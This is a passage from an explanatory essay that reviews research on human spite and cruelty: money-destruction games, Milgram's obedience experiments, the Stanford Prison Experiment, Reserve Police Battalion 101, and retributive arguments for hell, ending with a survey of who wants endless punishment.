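| Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | Not who had done it | 62.5% of players |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, open | Free | Yes | 8.5% of decisions |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, hidden | Free | Not usually | 39.4% of decisions |
| Abbink and Herrmann, open | 0.2 | Yes | 10% of players |
| Abbink and Herrmann, hidden | 0.2 | Not for certain | 25.8% of players |

When destruction is free, c/d is zero, so Abbink and Sadrieh's results are compatible with very weak spite, or even with none, since a selfish player is indifferent and might destroy out of boredom. Destruction rose sharply in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had kept destruction low in the open version.

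Abbink and Herrmann argue that more people destroyed money in the hidden version of their experiment because harming someone feels less wrong when chance could be to blame. Fear of later retaliation can't explain the gap, because there was no later round. A fixed spite weight can't explain it either, because chance might have destroyed the money anyway in the hidden version. Paying therefore added less damage on average, yet more than twice as many people paid. On these figures, about 10% of people will pay to harm a stranger openly, and another 16% will do so only if chance could be blamed.

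### Differences between places

In *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013) had 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia play the one-round game. The herders shared a language, an ethnic group and a religion, but grazing land in one area produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and in the other less than 100. Jeon and Mago report that 40% of herders from the poorer area paid to destroy another herder's money, compared with 23.3% of those from the better one.

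That is a difference of only about ten people. Prediger and colleagues argue that scarcity caused the difference, because the quality of the land depends on the soil and few people move between the areas. This makes it unlikely that spiteful people had ended up on bad land, but the two areas may differ in other ways. Fear does not seem to explain all of the destruction. Among herders who did not expect their partner to destroy anything, 22% in the poorer area and 7% in the better one still destroyed their partner's money.

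Scarcity did not make the herders less cooperative in a second game, in which they could contribute to a common fund. Those who had destroyed money tended to contribute more, whereas someone with a fixed positive spite weight should contribute less, since the fund also benefits the others.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, also compared cities around the world, using 16 groups of participants. People contributed to a common fund and could then punish each other. In some places they punished only members who took a share but put little in, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. Herrmann and colleagues call punishing high contributors antisocial punishment, and in some places there was enough of it to cancel the boost that punishment otherwise gives to cooperation. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly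 antisocial punishment* places students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich at the cooperative end of the range, and students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens at the other.

Antisocial punishment, the punishment of generous group members, was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. It may be partly spite, because the punisher gives up money to make a benefactor poorer. It may also be revenge, since people punished for contributing little can guess that the high contributors punished them. The results are therefore poor evidence that people in Athens are more spiteful than people in Zurich, and the two groups may just disagree about who has the right to punish.

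### Fair-minded and spiteful rejecters

A responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game also pays to destroy someone else's money. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, asked how many of these people care about fairness. Participants divided €20 in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. A fair-minded person should reject unequal offers and split the money equally as dictator. A spiteful person should also reject unequal offers, but keep everything as dictator. A selfish person should keep everything as dictator too, but accept any positive offer.

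| | City residents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 754 | 623 |
| Rejected every offer below an equal split | 45.5% | 18.8% |
| Of these rejecters, split equally as dictators | 70% | 72% |
| Of these rejecters, gave nothing as dictators | 17% | 15% |

Most rejecters were fair-minded by this test. Spiteful rejecters made up about 8% of all the city residents and 3% of all the students.

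These choices imply high spite weights. Someone who turns down €8 gives up €8 to cost the proposer €12, so α is at least two-thirds. These rejecters accepted an equal split, so α is at most 1. But the fair-minded rejecters made the same choices, and then gave away half of their money when they didn't have to. A single refusal therefore can't establish that someone is spiteful, however much it costs them.

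Brañas-Garza and colleagues treat the combination of rejecting unequal offers and giving nothing as an unequivocal sign of competitive spite. This combination distinguishes spite from fairness, but not from envy or anger. Someone who hates having less than the other player but doesn't mind having more would also refuse €8 and keep all €20, as would a selfish person who gets angry at a low offer.

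### Ruling out the other explanations

Giving both players the same amount removes most envy, because neither starts behind, but players may still destroy money to retaliate in advance for an attack they expect. According to Jeon and Mago, 56.3% of the people who destroyed money in Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version expected their partner to do the same, as did 85.7% in the open version. So about 11% of all players in the hidden version, and between 1% and 2% in the open one, destroyed money without expecting an attack. These figures may understate spite, because spiteful people may expect others to be spiteful too.

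A better solution is to make sure the person doing the harm cannot also be a victim. In Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, all the players chose what to burn, but only one player's choices, picked at random, took effect. Almost half the players still burned money. However, the game had rich and poor players, and three-quarters of participants seemed to want the richest to lose the most, so envy or a dislike of inequality could explain much of the burning.

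Jeon and Mago describe four further experiments in which only one side could do harm. The shares who did so were 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5%. The 11% comes from an online experiment of their own in which destruction was free, so it sets no useful lower limit on α. These one-sided games come closest to isolating spite, and their rates of destruction are well below the headline figures from games in which both sides can attack.

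Even in a one-sided game with equal starting amounts, people can destroy money because of a grievance against somebody other than the victim. Grosch and Rau (2020), in *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, had people work and then paid only half of them, chosen at random, for their performance. Those who got nothing destroyed more of their co-workers' money than unpaid people did under fairer procedures, although the co-workers had done nothing wrong. This happened whether or not the unpaid workers disliked inequality in general.

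Confusion about the rules explains little of the burning. Zizzo and Oswald explained the rules aloud in about half of their 1998 sessions and used a questionnaire to identify people who had misunderstood. Among people who understood the game, 58% of those who had heard the explanation burned money, compared with 67% of those who had not.

Boredom is a more serious problem. In most of these games, a player can either destroy something or do nothing, and doing nothing is dull. Abbink and Sadrieh hid the choice inside a long, tedious task, both for this reason and to make it less obvious what they were studying. Jeon and Mago cite a 2022 experiment by Müller and colleagues in which destruction fell significantly when participants had another activity alongside the game. Another remedy is to let people pay to help as well as to harm, as Watson and colleagues did in the online game described earlier,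 so that someone who only wants to affect the outcome can do so by helping.

### From small stakes to large ones

The basic finding has held up well. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed money in about 30% of the cases where they could. The rate was 34% in joy-of-destruction games and 23% in money-burning games. Unpublished studies found, if anything, more destruction than published ones, so publication bias does not explain the result. People also destroyed more in field experiments than in the laboratory, so the artificial setting of the laboratory does not explain it either.

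The 30% includes frightened, envious and indignant participants, so it is not the share of people who are spiteful. Cahlíková, Celik Katreniak and colleagues tested more than ten thousand people, including nationally representative samples of adults, in *Nastiness in Groups*. Jeon and Mago report that roughly 4% of people in these experiments harmed others when they decided alone and 13% when they decided as part of a group.

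Karakostas and colleagues also found that people destroyed money less often when they had earned it than when the experimenter had given it to them. Destruction seemed less common when third parties could see it. In the joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, it was also less common when people had to pay for it. In a serious negotiation, people have usually worked for what they stand to lose, and somebody is often watching, so destruction is probably less common there.

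There is little direct evidence on how the size of the stakes affects burning. Jeon and Mago report that people destroyed slightly less when the money was real rather than imaginary. Zizzo and Oswald mention ultimatum experiments in which people behaved similarly with small and large sums, but they add that only further experiments could show whether this also applies to burning. In theory, a fixed spite weight makes the size of the stakes irrelevant, because c and d grow in proportion. This is hard to believe of real people, since those who would give up €8 to annoy a stranger would probably not give up their savings to ruin one. However, the price can be low relative to the damage even when the stakes are high. Someone who can do £1 million of damage for £20,000 needs a spite weight of only 0.02, the same as a player who burned at 2p to the pound.

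The experiment most like a war is a game by Abbink and de Haan (2014), which Jeon and Mago describe. Two players built up earnings over several rounds, and a player could pay to wipe out everything the other had earned and leave them unable to hit back. Nobody did this when only one player had the power, but when both had it, the rate of destruction was 77.8%, and most of the attacks came in the first round. In a simpler version by Simunovic and colleagues (2013), about half of the players attacked when both sides could, but most defended themselves instead when the game let them.

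## Does cruelty come from the person or the situation?

A change in the rules of Abbink and de Haan's game made destruction common, although the players were presumably no nastier in one version than in the other. Situationists think that cruelty outside the laboratory also depends on the situation, and that most ordinary people will do terrible things under the right pressures. The dispositional view is that a minority of people are inclined to be cruel and seek out or create occasions for it.

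### Milgram's experiments

The most famous evidence for situationism comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale. A volunteer, the "teacher", tested another man, the "learner", on pairs of words. An experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for each mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, the teacher could hear him screaming in the next room, but 25 of the 40 teachers still went up to 450 volts. That was about 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted.

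Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results against his handwritten data sheets. The table shows the results for some of the versions.

| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
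| Someone else gives the shocks while the teacher reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Two other teachers (both actors) refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter is called away | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

In the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment where obeying the experimenter meant going up to 450 volts, 43.6% of participants went that far. This average depends on which versions Milgram ran, so it is a poor measure of how obedient people are in general. The differences between versions are more informative. Haslam and colleagues found eight features that independently predicted obedience, and the strongest predictor was whether the experimenter ordered the teacher to increase the shocks.

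By one standard measure, all the coded features of Milgram's experiments together accounted for about 30% of the variation in who obeyed. Some of the rest must come from differences between people, since 15 of the 40 participants in the baseline version refused to finish. But not all of it should be credited to personality, because the experimenter often departed from his script and many participants suspected that the set-up was not real.

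Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full experiment, so in 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated it only up to 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In the version he copied, 79% of Milgram's participants who continued past that point went on to 450 volts. Burger found that 70% of his participants were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. This is good evidence that obedience has not disappeared since the 1960s, although we can only guess how many of Burger's participants would have gone to 450 volts.

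In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) used a similar short procedure in Poland, and 36 of 40 participants gave the 150-volt shock. They removed the learner's final demand to be released, so this figure isn't comparable with Burger's. When participants first helped the learner memorise the material, 31 of 40 went to 150 volts. That difference could be due to chance, but those who had taught the learner also needed more prompting to continue.

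### Obedience, indifference and enjoyment

Obeying an order to hurt someone is not sadism. An obedient person may care about the victim, and so have a negative α towards him, but find refusing even harder than causing pain. He stops when nobody is giving orders. An indifferent person also stops unless he has something to gain, while a sadist may carry on.

The version of Milgram's experiment in which teachers freely chose the shock level is the most useful for detecting sadism. Only one of the 40 teachers went to 450 volts, and Milgram reported that 38 never went above 150. In another version, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to continue. None of the 20 teachers went to 450 volts, although the learner's consent would have given a sadist an excuse to do so.

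With only 40 people, the free-choice result is compatible with between about 0.1% and 13% of the population choosing the maximum. The man who chose it may not have enjoyed doing so, and any sadists in the sample may have held back because a scientist was watching. Still, the result makes it very unlikely that sadism explains why 25 of 40 people obeyed in the baseline version.

Most participants in Milgram's experiments do not seem to have been indifferent, since many sweated, laughed nervously and tried to argue their way out. One reason they continued may be that refusing meant confronting the experimenter in person. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's versions in which an average of 55% of participants went to the end when stopping required such a confrontation, compared with 11% when it did not. In a French version staged as a television game show, people who gave stronger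 shocks tended to be more agreeable and conscientious, the opposite of what one would expect from sadists.

Obeying also seems to dull people's reactions to the harm they do. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar describes experiments in which about 800 volunteers could give someone real shocks. Only 27 disobeyed her, 21 of them to spare the victim. Compared with people who chose freely, people following orders felt less responsible and less guilty, and had less empathy for the victim's pain.

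It may make little difference to the victim whether his torturer is obedient or sadistic. But an obedient torturer stops when his orders change, so the person to bargain with is whoever gives the orders.

### Followers who believe in the cause

Alexander Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that Milgram's participants were engaged followers, who continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific value of the work. They reject the idea that people obey blindly, and think leaders get people to act cruelly by presenting the cruelty as virtuous.

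Critics of the view that participants in Milgram's experiment obeyed blindly point to the prompts the experimenter used when a "teacher" hesitated. Teachers tended to continue when he said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. If they had been obeying blindly, a direct order should have worked best. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that "no choice" contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time. The direct order also came last, so only people who had resisted all the other prompts heard it.

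Other evidence for engaged followership is mixed. *Shock Treatment* describes a study in which observers read about different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how strongly each would make them identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where they expected to identify more with the experimenter. Milgram had not measured identification, so these were guesses made decades later. Grzyb and Dolinski object that in one of the versions with the highest obedience, experts expected participants to identify more with the learner. This weakens the theory but does not refute it, because identification could still explain why obedience varies between versions.

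Haslam and colleagues found that the setting of Milgram's experiment made no independent difference to obedience. Haslam and Reicher mention that fewer people obeyed when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a commercial building in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 went to 450 volts. But 20 of 40 did so in an earlier run of the same script at Yale.

In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues gave participants an online task modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, participants completed more of the task when they thought it would advance neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study did not replicate this. Grzyb and Dolinski cite another experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they believed they were helping with a marketing test. This suggests that obedience doesn't require devotion to science, though participants may still have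 wanted to help the people running the test.

Engaged followership is a more convincing explanation when people show initiative. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths, claimed he had only followed orders. Haslam and Reicher cite historians who found that he had worked out many of the practical details himself. He also defied his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was not committed enough to the killing. Before his trial he said his one regret was not having killed more Jews. He acted from spite, in the form of hostility to a group, rather than from obedience or indifference, whether or not he took pleasure in his victims' pain.

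### Two mock prisons

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his team at Stanford University randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a basement. Some guards abused the prisoners so badly that Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He concluded that the role itself had made them brutal, even without orders.

However, Zimbardo had told the guards beforehand that they could make the prisoners feel bored, afraid and powerless, and that "we" would take away their individuality. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier later found in the experiment's archive that the experimenters had also supplied many of the rules and told the guards what results they hoped for. In one recording, the student acting as prison warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. The Psychologist's *Time to change the story* concludes that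 the experimenters treated the guards almost as research assistants. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* argues from the same archive that the role of guard alone did not make people cruel.

The coaching weakens Zimbardo's claim about roles, but the situation is still much to blame. The coaching also doesn't explain why only some of the guards became brutal. The most cruel guard was inventive, and one of his prisoners, imagining himself as a guard, later told him, "I don't think it would have been such a masterpiece". The guard later said he had been playing a character from a prison film. He may have been enjoying the prisoners' distress, his own performance, or both.

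The students may also have been unusual to begin with. For *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements for student volunteers. One copied Zimbardo's advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life", and the other left out "of prison life". Volunteers for the prison study scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy and altruism. In a passage quoted by The Psychologist, Carnahan and McFarland suggest that similar people may have weakened each other's restraint, both at Stanford and at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees.

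Carnahan and McFarland's study is the most direct evidence that people with cruel tendencies choose settings where they can act on them, but it measured questionnaire answers rather than behavior in a simulated prison. Zimbardo had also screened his applicants for psychological problems. Self-selection could explain why the young men went along so readily with the coaching, but it cannot explain why the guards behaved worse than the prisoners, because Zimbardo assigned the roles at random.

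Haslam and Reicher ran their own mock prison with the BBC in 2001 and did not lead the guards. The guards never united, but the prisoners did, and they overthrew the guards and set up a more equal system. Before the study ended, some participants grew dissatisfied with this system and planned a hierarchy harsher than the original. So a guard's role is not enough to produce tyranny, but a committed minority may be able to impose it when a system is failing. The men knew they would be on television, which may have restrained the guards, so we can learn little from the study about how they would have behaved in private.

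### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in the Second World War, provides a much more serious test because its members really killed people. It had about 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from the Hamburg area. On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly. He was visibly distressed and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The others carried out the massacre, in which some 1,500 people died. By the end of 1943, the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and sent another 45,000 to the death camp at Treblinka.

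The historian Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), relied mainly on statements the men gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. He argued that conformity, deference to authority, ambition, the brutalising effects of war and years of racist propaganda explained most of what they did. He divided them into a core of increasingly eager killers, a larger group who did what they were told, and less than 20% who refused to shoot or avoided it. Browning noticed that Zimbardo's guards had fallen into similar groups.

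Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), used much of the same testimony to argue that the men killed because they thought it was right. In his view, German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" hatred of Jews, and the regime only had to release it. He stressed cruelty nobody had ordered, such as beating and humiliating people before shooting them, and the photographs some of the men took as souvenirs.

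Trapp's offer to excuse men from the shooting is evidence that they had a choice, and historians have not found a case of a German facing severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. But stepping forward meant leaving the killing to one's comrades and perhaps looking weak. As in Milgram's experiments, refusing could be socially painful even when it was not dangerous.

The testimony cannot show how many of the men hated their victims, because the men were talking to prosecutors and had good reason to hide any hatred or enjoyment. Goldhagen therefore discounted many of their claims of reluctance, which is understandable but makes his argument hard to disprove. Browning later pointed to 14 men from Luxembourg in the battalion, who had not grown up in German political culture. They seem to have behaved much like the others, although the evidence is thin.

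Browning's account fits the whole battalion better, because it explains both the reluctant majority and why some men became more willing over time. Goldhagen is right that conformity doesn't explain cruelty beyond what a man's orders required. But he attributed that cruelty to a hatred shared by a whole society, not to unusually sadistic personalities. Both accounts imply that a state can carry out mass murder without recruiting many sadists, although those it does recruit will have many opportunities to be cruel.

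### Harsh societies and dark traits

Situations can also change people over a longer period. Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, used an online questionnaire to compare levels of D, the disposition thought to be common to all dark traits, among almost 1.8 million people in 183 countries and another 144,576 in the 50 American states. According to Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, the researchers combined figures on corruption, inequality, poverty and homicide from 2000 to 2004 into a single index of how harsh each society had been about 20 years earlier.

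People in harsher societies tended to score higher on D, and the link was stronger among younger people. A University of Copenhagen press release called the link moderate, but Zettler described it as small in BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*. Clear exceptions included Zambia, which had harsh conditions but low scores, and Singapore, which had good conditions but high scores.

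Zettler and colleagues used the 20-year gap to make it less likely that dark personalities had caused the harsh conditions. That helps only a little, because corruption and poverty tend to persist. A country that was corrupt in 2002 was probably corrupt in 1980, and its people's conduct may have been part of the reason. Something else, such as a history of war, could have caused both the harsh conditions and the dark personalities. The researchers did not know how long participants had lived where they took the test, and people who seek out an online personality test may not resemble their neighbours. Most people reject dark statements, so careless answers near the middle of the scale would make a country look darker than it is.

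BBC Science Focus describes another study, of 49 countries, in which psychopathy and Machiavellianism were unrelated to measures of a society's health. Only narcissism was higher in countries with more corruption.

Even if harsh conditions raise D, they may not make people more sadistic. Someone in a corrupt country may learn to cheat because everyone else does, without enjoying anyone's losses. The economist Jonathan Schulz found that people in Morocco and the United States were about equally willing to cooperate fairly, but Moroccans cooperated less because they expected less fairness from others. Better institutions could change that behaviour quickly, since people are already willing to cooperate. The earlier finding that Congolese fighters' appetite for violence rose with the number of kinds of violence they had committed is closer to evidence that a situation can create enjoyment of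 violence.

### Choosing people and changing institutions

If cruelty came mainly from personality, the best way to prevent it would be to keep cruel people out of positions where they could do harm. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) recommends developing screening tests that are hard to cheat. If cruelty came mainly from situations, screening would achieve little, and prevention would depend on measures such as independent inspections, clear limits on orders, and protection for people who refuse them. Milgram's results suggest that people are more likely to refuse after seeing others do so, since only four in 40 teachers continued after seeing two others stop.

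The evidence suggests that cruelty comes from both the person and the situation, which is a reason to use both screening and oversight. As an invented example, suppose that a prison has 100 guards and that 20 of them are cruel, because the job attracts cruel people. With weak oversight, a cruel guard has an 80% chance of seriously abusing a prisoner, and an ordinary guard has a 10% chance. Strong oversight reduces these chances to 10% and 1%, and screening replaces 16 of the 20 cruel guards with ordinary ones. On average, 24 guards would seriously abuse a prisoner with neither measure, about 13 with screening alone, about 3 with strong oversight alone, and about 1 with both.

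| | Abusive guards with weak oversight | Abusive guards with strong oversight |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 24 | 2.8 |
| Screening | 12.8 | 1.4 |

In this example, oversight prevents more abuse than screening does, but screening still halves the abuse that remains. Screening prevents about 11 cases when oversight is weak and between one and two when it is strong, so it is a useful safeguard in case the institution fails. But if most cruel applicants lie and the test catches only four of the 20, screening prevents fewer than three cases even under weak oversight.

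Personality matters more in a leader whom nobody supervises. Althaus and Baumann accept that economic, political and other systemic forces largely shape history, but argue that a leader's personality can still make a substantial difference, at least in an autocracy. On the figures above, replacing a cruel ruler with an ordinary one would reduce the chance of serious abuse by the ruler from 80% to 10%. A cruel ruler could also abolish oversight of the prison, which would raise the number of abusive guards among the same staff from about three to 24.

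## Retribution, hell and the wish to make wrongdoers suffer

People may want others to suffer because they think the suffering is deserved, even if they are neither cruel nor following orders. Most people who feel this way about serious crimes would call it a sense of justice rather than ill will. In a negotiation it can still work like spite, because they count someone else's suffering as a gain. The extent depends on how much suffering they think wrongdoers deserve and whether they would trade any of it for something else.

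### Desert and its limits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines retributive justice by three principles. People who commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. It is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to make them suffer that much. It is wrong to punish innocent people on purpose, or to punish guilty people more than they deserve.

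A thought experiment isolates the second principle. A judge has to sentence a rapist who can no longer rape because of an illness. She could send him to live at leisure on a tropical island and post staged videos of him in prison clothes. If nobody found out, the videos would deter other people as effectively as a real sentence. Many people still feel he should be punished more harshly. Some may just dislike the deception, but that is a reason to be honest with the public, not to make him suffer.

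The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution may involve no emotion, or only pleasure that justice is done. An avenger wants to hurt the man who killed his brother, whereas a retributivist wants someone with the proper authority to punish that man and the killers of strangers too.

Whether the wish to punish has a limit matters more for bargaining than the emotion behind it. An avenger's spite weight towards his enemy may stay positive however much the enemy suffers, whereas a retributivist's should turn negative once the offender has suffered as much as he deserves. If a thief deserves one year in prison and has served two, a consistent retributivist would give something up to get him out.

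In practice the two motives are hard to separate. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who had defended retributivism, later suspected that it would have appealed to him less if he had been kinder and less angry. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it mysterious that two evils, wickedness and suffering, could combine to make something good. Michael Moore, who defends retributivism, replies that he hopes he would feel "guilty unto death" and welcome his punishment if he had committed a horrible crime, and that it would be condescending to expect less of others. This is a good argument that wrongdoers should feel guilty, but it doesn't show that other people should make them suffer more.

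### From limited desert to endless punishment

Proportionality seems to rule out punishing anyone forever. Suppose a murderer deserves 100 years of suffering for each victim. Someone responsible for six million deaths would deserve 600 million years, and then his punishment would have to stop. Theologians who believe in an endless hell have therefore needed a further argument.

The best-known argument relies on the status of the victim. According to *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of*, the medieval theologian Anselm held that people owe God perfect honour, so any sin puts them infinitely in debt, and the preacher Jonathan Edwards argued similarly from God's infinite nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* sets out the reasoning in numbered steps, which shorten to four:

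1. A crime is more serious when its victim has a higher status.
2. God's status is infinite, so a crime against God is infinitely serious.
3. Every sin is a crime against God.
4. More serious crimes deserve more serious punishments, so every sin deserves an infinite one.

The first step, that a wrong is more serious when its victim has higher status, fits the common view that killing a person is worse than killing a dog. It works less well among people, since killing a saint's best friend seems no worse than killing a criminal's. Even if seriousness rises with status, it might level off instead of rising without limit. The third step, that every wrong is also a wrong against God, has to cover a thief who has never heard of God. Defenders reply that someone who harms a baby also wrongs its mother, and that God cares about everyone in a similar way. But the conclusion makes a planned murder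 and a petty theft equally serious. Defenders can say that hell is harsher for worse sinners, though the thief would still be there forever.

Thomas Aquinas gives a different argument in *Of The Debt Of Punishment*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. He says a punishment must match the sin in severity but need not match it in duration, and notes that courts may imprison someone for life for a murder that took a moment. In his view, punishment lasts as long as the disorder the sin caused. A sin that destroys a person's love of God causes a disorder the sinner cannot repair, so the punishment never ends.

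The comparison with prison supports a long punishment but not an endless one. Aquinas also accepts that God could repair the disorder, so the argument needs a reason why God does not. In a note to *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of another work by Aquinas, the translator doubts that philosophy alone can prove more than that the sinner never reaches God. Whether the sinner continues to exist in that state is a separate question.

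Aquinas says that the sinner's loss of God is infinite but that the "pain of sense" is finite in severity. However, a finite pain that never eases adds up to an infinite total over endless time. The total stays finite only if the pain fades quickly enough. For example, pain that started at 100 units a year and halved every year would never add up to more than 200.

Aquinas also quotes Pope Gregory the Great, who thought the wicked would sin forever if they could live forever. Gregory is defending punishment for what people would have done, and he assumes that none of them would ever change their minds.

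### Hell in scripture and theology

The Bible and the Qur'an both contain vivid descriptions of hell. In Matthew's gospel, people who failed to care for the needy go away "into eternal punishment", and the Book of Revelation describes a lake of fire where the torment never stops. The Qur'an says that God will replace the burnt skins of unbelievers so that they keep feeling the fire. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) cites two sayings of Muhammad, from one of the most authoritative Sunni collections, according to which 100 or even 1,000 people go to hell for every one who goes to paradise.

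They also quote Aquinas as writing that the blessed in heaven "will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", and that they see the sufferings of the damned so that their own happiness will be more delightful. In the full text, New Advent's *The relations of the saints towards the damned*, the words about rejoicing come from an argument that precedes Aquinas's own answer. He answers that the blessed rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, and that the punishment causes their joy only indirectly. Rejoicing in the punishment as such, he says, would be hatred.

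*Seeing the Damned from Heaven* (2022), a blog post on the passage, adds that the Latin word *poena*, translated here as "sufferings", nearly always means punishment. Aquinas never finished the *Summa*. A close associate put this part together from one of Aquinas's earliest works, so nobody knows what he would have written later.

The doctrine is still severe. The same text says the blessed feel no pity for the damned, because they cannot want to end a punishment that God's justice requires. The blessed are not sadists under the narrow definition, but anyone who tried to bargain with them for the release of the damned would fail.

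Many believers reject this picture of hell. The table compares the main alternatives.

| View | What happens to wrongdoers after death | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | They suffer consciously forever and cannot escape | Punishment |
| Annihilationist | They cease to exist, perhaps after a period of suffering | Punishment or mercy |
| Free will | They remain apart from God, in some versions only until they repent | Respect for their choice |
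| Universalist | They suffer for a time at most and then join God | Justice or love |
| Hindu and Buddhist (Naraka) | They suffer until they have used up their bad karma | Natural consequence of their acts |

A church council condemned universalism in 553. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* points out that this strictly committed the church only to the belief that some people are lost forever, not to endless torment. Althaus and co-authors acknowledge that universalism and annihilationism are now popular among lay Christians and widely supported among scholars, and that the Sufi tradition in Islam emphasises God's mercy over retribution.

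People who believe in an endless hell can tell anyone who proposes to build one that judgment belongs to God alone. Althaus and co-authors know of no serious theologian who has suggested that humans should create a hell, and they expect that most would call the idea blasphemy. The reply also fits retributivism, which requires a legitimate punisher. Aquinas says that a sinner offends against his own reason, human law and God's government, and is punished by remorse, human penalties and divine penalties respectively. A human court that tried to punish someone forever would be claiming God's role without knowing, as God does, who deserves it.

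Belief in hell could make people more hostile to those they expect to go there. Reece, Van Tongeren and Van Cappellen (2023), in *Eternal outgroups*, surveyed 3,996 American adults in four studies. Religious beliefs about the afterlife predicted prejudice against groups with opposing values, even after the researchers controlled for how religious people were. But secular beliefs, such as the belief that death is the end, also predicted this prejudice, which suggests that hell is not the only source of the hostility. Feeling cold towards a group is also very different from wanting its members to suffer forever.

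### A survey in six countries

To find out how many people want endless punishment, Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of 1,084. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. In paraphrase, these were:

- If there were no hell, people should create one to make all evil people suffer terribly forever.
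- The world should have a system that inflicts unbearable, endless pain on those who deserve it.
- I would create such a system if I could.

To pass the researchers' combined test, participants had to agree, choose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of all people deserve such pain forever. The table shows how many passed.

| Countries | Create a hell | Want such a system | Would create the system |
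|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and Pakistan | 11–14% | 8–11% | 7–11% |
| China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey | 19–25% | 19–24% | 16–23% |

Over half of all participants, including those who failed the combined test, thought that at least 1% of humanity, or more than 80 million people, deserve unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the share at 7% or more.

The combined test removed many people who had agreed with a single statement. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create a hell, 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% also said that at least 1% of people deserve it. The last condition concerns scale rather than consistency. It would exclude someone who consistently wanted an eternal hell for only a few thousand mass murderers, so the test may miss some people with very alarming views.

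Careless answers are a bigger problem. The researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the people they surveyed, mostly for failing attention checks, admitting to dishonest answers or contradicting themselves. In Pakistan only 13% of participants remained, and many of their answers were still inconsistent. Someone clicking at random would pass the combined test, by both agreeing and choosing "forever", about 4% of the time, since three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement and "forever" was one of 11 options. Random clicking alone can't explain the results, but someone who tended to pick the most extreme option would pass much more often. A stricter selection of 748 participants gave similar but slightly less retributive results.

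The samples were also unrepresentative. Among Americans recruited through one online platform, 39% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% on another, a figure much closer to those from representative surveys. The main American and British samples came from the first platform, while those from the other four countries came from the second. Differences between countries may partly reflect the platforms or the translations, although professionals did the translating, so the survey is a poor basis for ranking countries.

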